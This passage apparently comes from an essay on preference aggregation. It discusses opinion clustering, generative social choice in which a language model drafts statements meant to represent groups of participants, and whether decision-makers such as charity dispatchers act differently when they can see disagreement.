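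In *opinion clustering*, used by the online platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. The ten participants in the opening example might split six to four on "poor neighbourhoods should come first" but nearly all agree that "every organisation should get something each month". Their weights for need and distance could not have revealed this agreement. The groups depend on which statements people wrote and on how many groups the software forms.

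With *generative social choice*, a language model writes new statements on behalf of the participants. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a trial that condensed the written opinions of 100 people into five statements. Procaccia explains the model's two tasks in the lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026). The first is to predict from a person's survey answers how satisfied they would be with a given statement. The second is to write a statement that makes the r-th most satisfied person in a given set as satisfied as possible.

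With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The model writes a statement that suits a group of 20 as well as possible, and the system sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80 until there are five statements. The aim is *justified representation*, which means that a group that shares a view and is large enough to deserve a statement should get one.

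The guarantee holds if the model performs both tasks perfectly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops further guarantees and tests a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compares several ways of producing group statements and describes generative social choice as the only one so far with provable guarantees of representation. One can also simply ask a language model for a summary, but nothing then ensures that the summary represents smaller groups.

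The number of statements affects how well they show disagreement. Of the ten participants, six care most about need and four about distance. With five statements, each represents two people, so three can be about need and two about distance. With only two statements, each has to represent five people. The first can represent five of the six who care most about need, but the second then has to suit the sixth as well as the four who care most about distance. The model may therefore write a vague compromise, and the decision-maker would not learn that four people firmly disagree with the rest.

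### Whether seeing disagreement changes decisions

Robertson and colleagues write that collecting preferences shows decision-makers how people's priorities vary, and they cite jury learning as an example. The methods above can reveal disagreement, but it is harder to show that decision-makers act differently once they see it.

The food charity's models revealed disagreements that its employees hadn't known about, but the trial did not test whether seeing the groups' rankings changed dispatchers' choices.

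Gordon and colleagues measured how the moderators' juries changed a computer's decisions, but didn't test whether moderators who saw a divided jury would overrule the verdict or look at a comment again. They cite an earlier experiment that comes closer, in which people reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when a system gave them arguments for competing answers. But researchers simulated that system, and reading an argument may affect people differently from seeing that a jury was split seven to five.

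Most newer studies of aggregation don't test whether seeing disagreement changes a decision. In 2026, Baharav and colleagues calculated how closely each rule's rankings matched participants' weights, but no official saw the results or had to act on them. Their figures can help a decision-maker choose a rule, but they can't show whether a dispatcher who sees that volunteers object to a recipient will choose a different one.

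A charity could test this by showing dispatchers the groups' rankings for a random half of its donations, then comparing how often they chose an organisation that one group had ranked low in each half. A difference would show that the rankings had some influence, but the decisions would not necessarily be better, because a dispatcher who sees that the groups disagree might feel free to follow her own taste. To check whether the decisions had improved, the charity could show participants both sets of choices, unlabelled, and ask which they preferred.

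### One binding result or a report of differences

A binding result is practical partly because a busy dispatcher can't consider four groups' objections to every donation. It also limits favouritism, which a report of differences could make easier to hide. When participants split six to four, an official who already prefers one option can always point out that some of them agree.

Participants have reason to want a binding rule too. Some spent many hours building their models for the food charity, and a dispatcher who is only required to look at the results can ignore that work. The charity can also test a fixed rule on past donations before using it, which is much harder with a dispatcher's judgement.

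A rule that reports only the winning option gives the same answer whether the vote was six to four or unanimous. A narrow majority may not be reliable, since participants in the kidney surveys often changed their answers to difficult questions. A report that includes people's reasons can also lead to a solution that wasn't among the options, which combining their weights can't do. If the four participants care about distance because volunteers pay for their own petrol, the charity could pay for it, and much of the disagreement might disappear.

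For frequent decisions, there is a stronger case for a binding rule that the decision-maker chooses after seeing a report of the differences. The charity could look at the spread of weights, discuss a few cases like X, Y and Z with participants, and publish its chosen rule and the reasons for it. People could then review only the decisions on which reasonable rules disagree. If Z scored 0.95 on both need and distance, all ten participants would rank it first and nobody would need to review the delivery. With Z at 0.45, total utility and the rule that protects the worst-off person pick different organisations, so the computer could pass the choice to a dispatcher.

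In jury learning, the moderators' juries changed about one decision in seven, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. Comparing more rules will flag a larger share of cases. The dispatcher would need enough time to consider each case, and should record a reason so that participants can check whether the same group keeps losing. Transplant teams have less time because a donated organ doesn't last long, so they would have to settle most disagreements in advance, using hypothetical patients.
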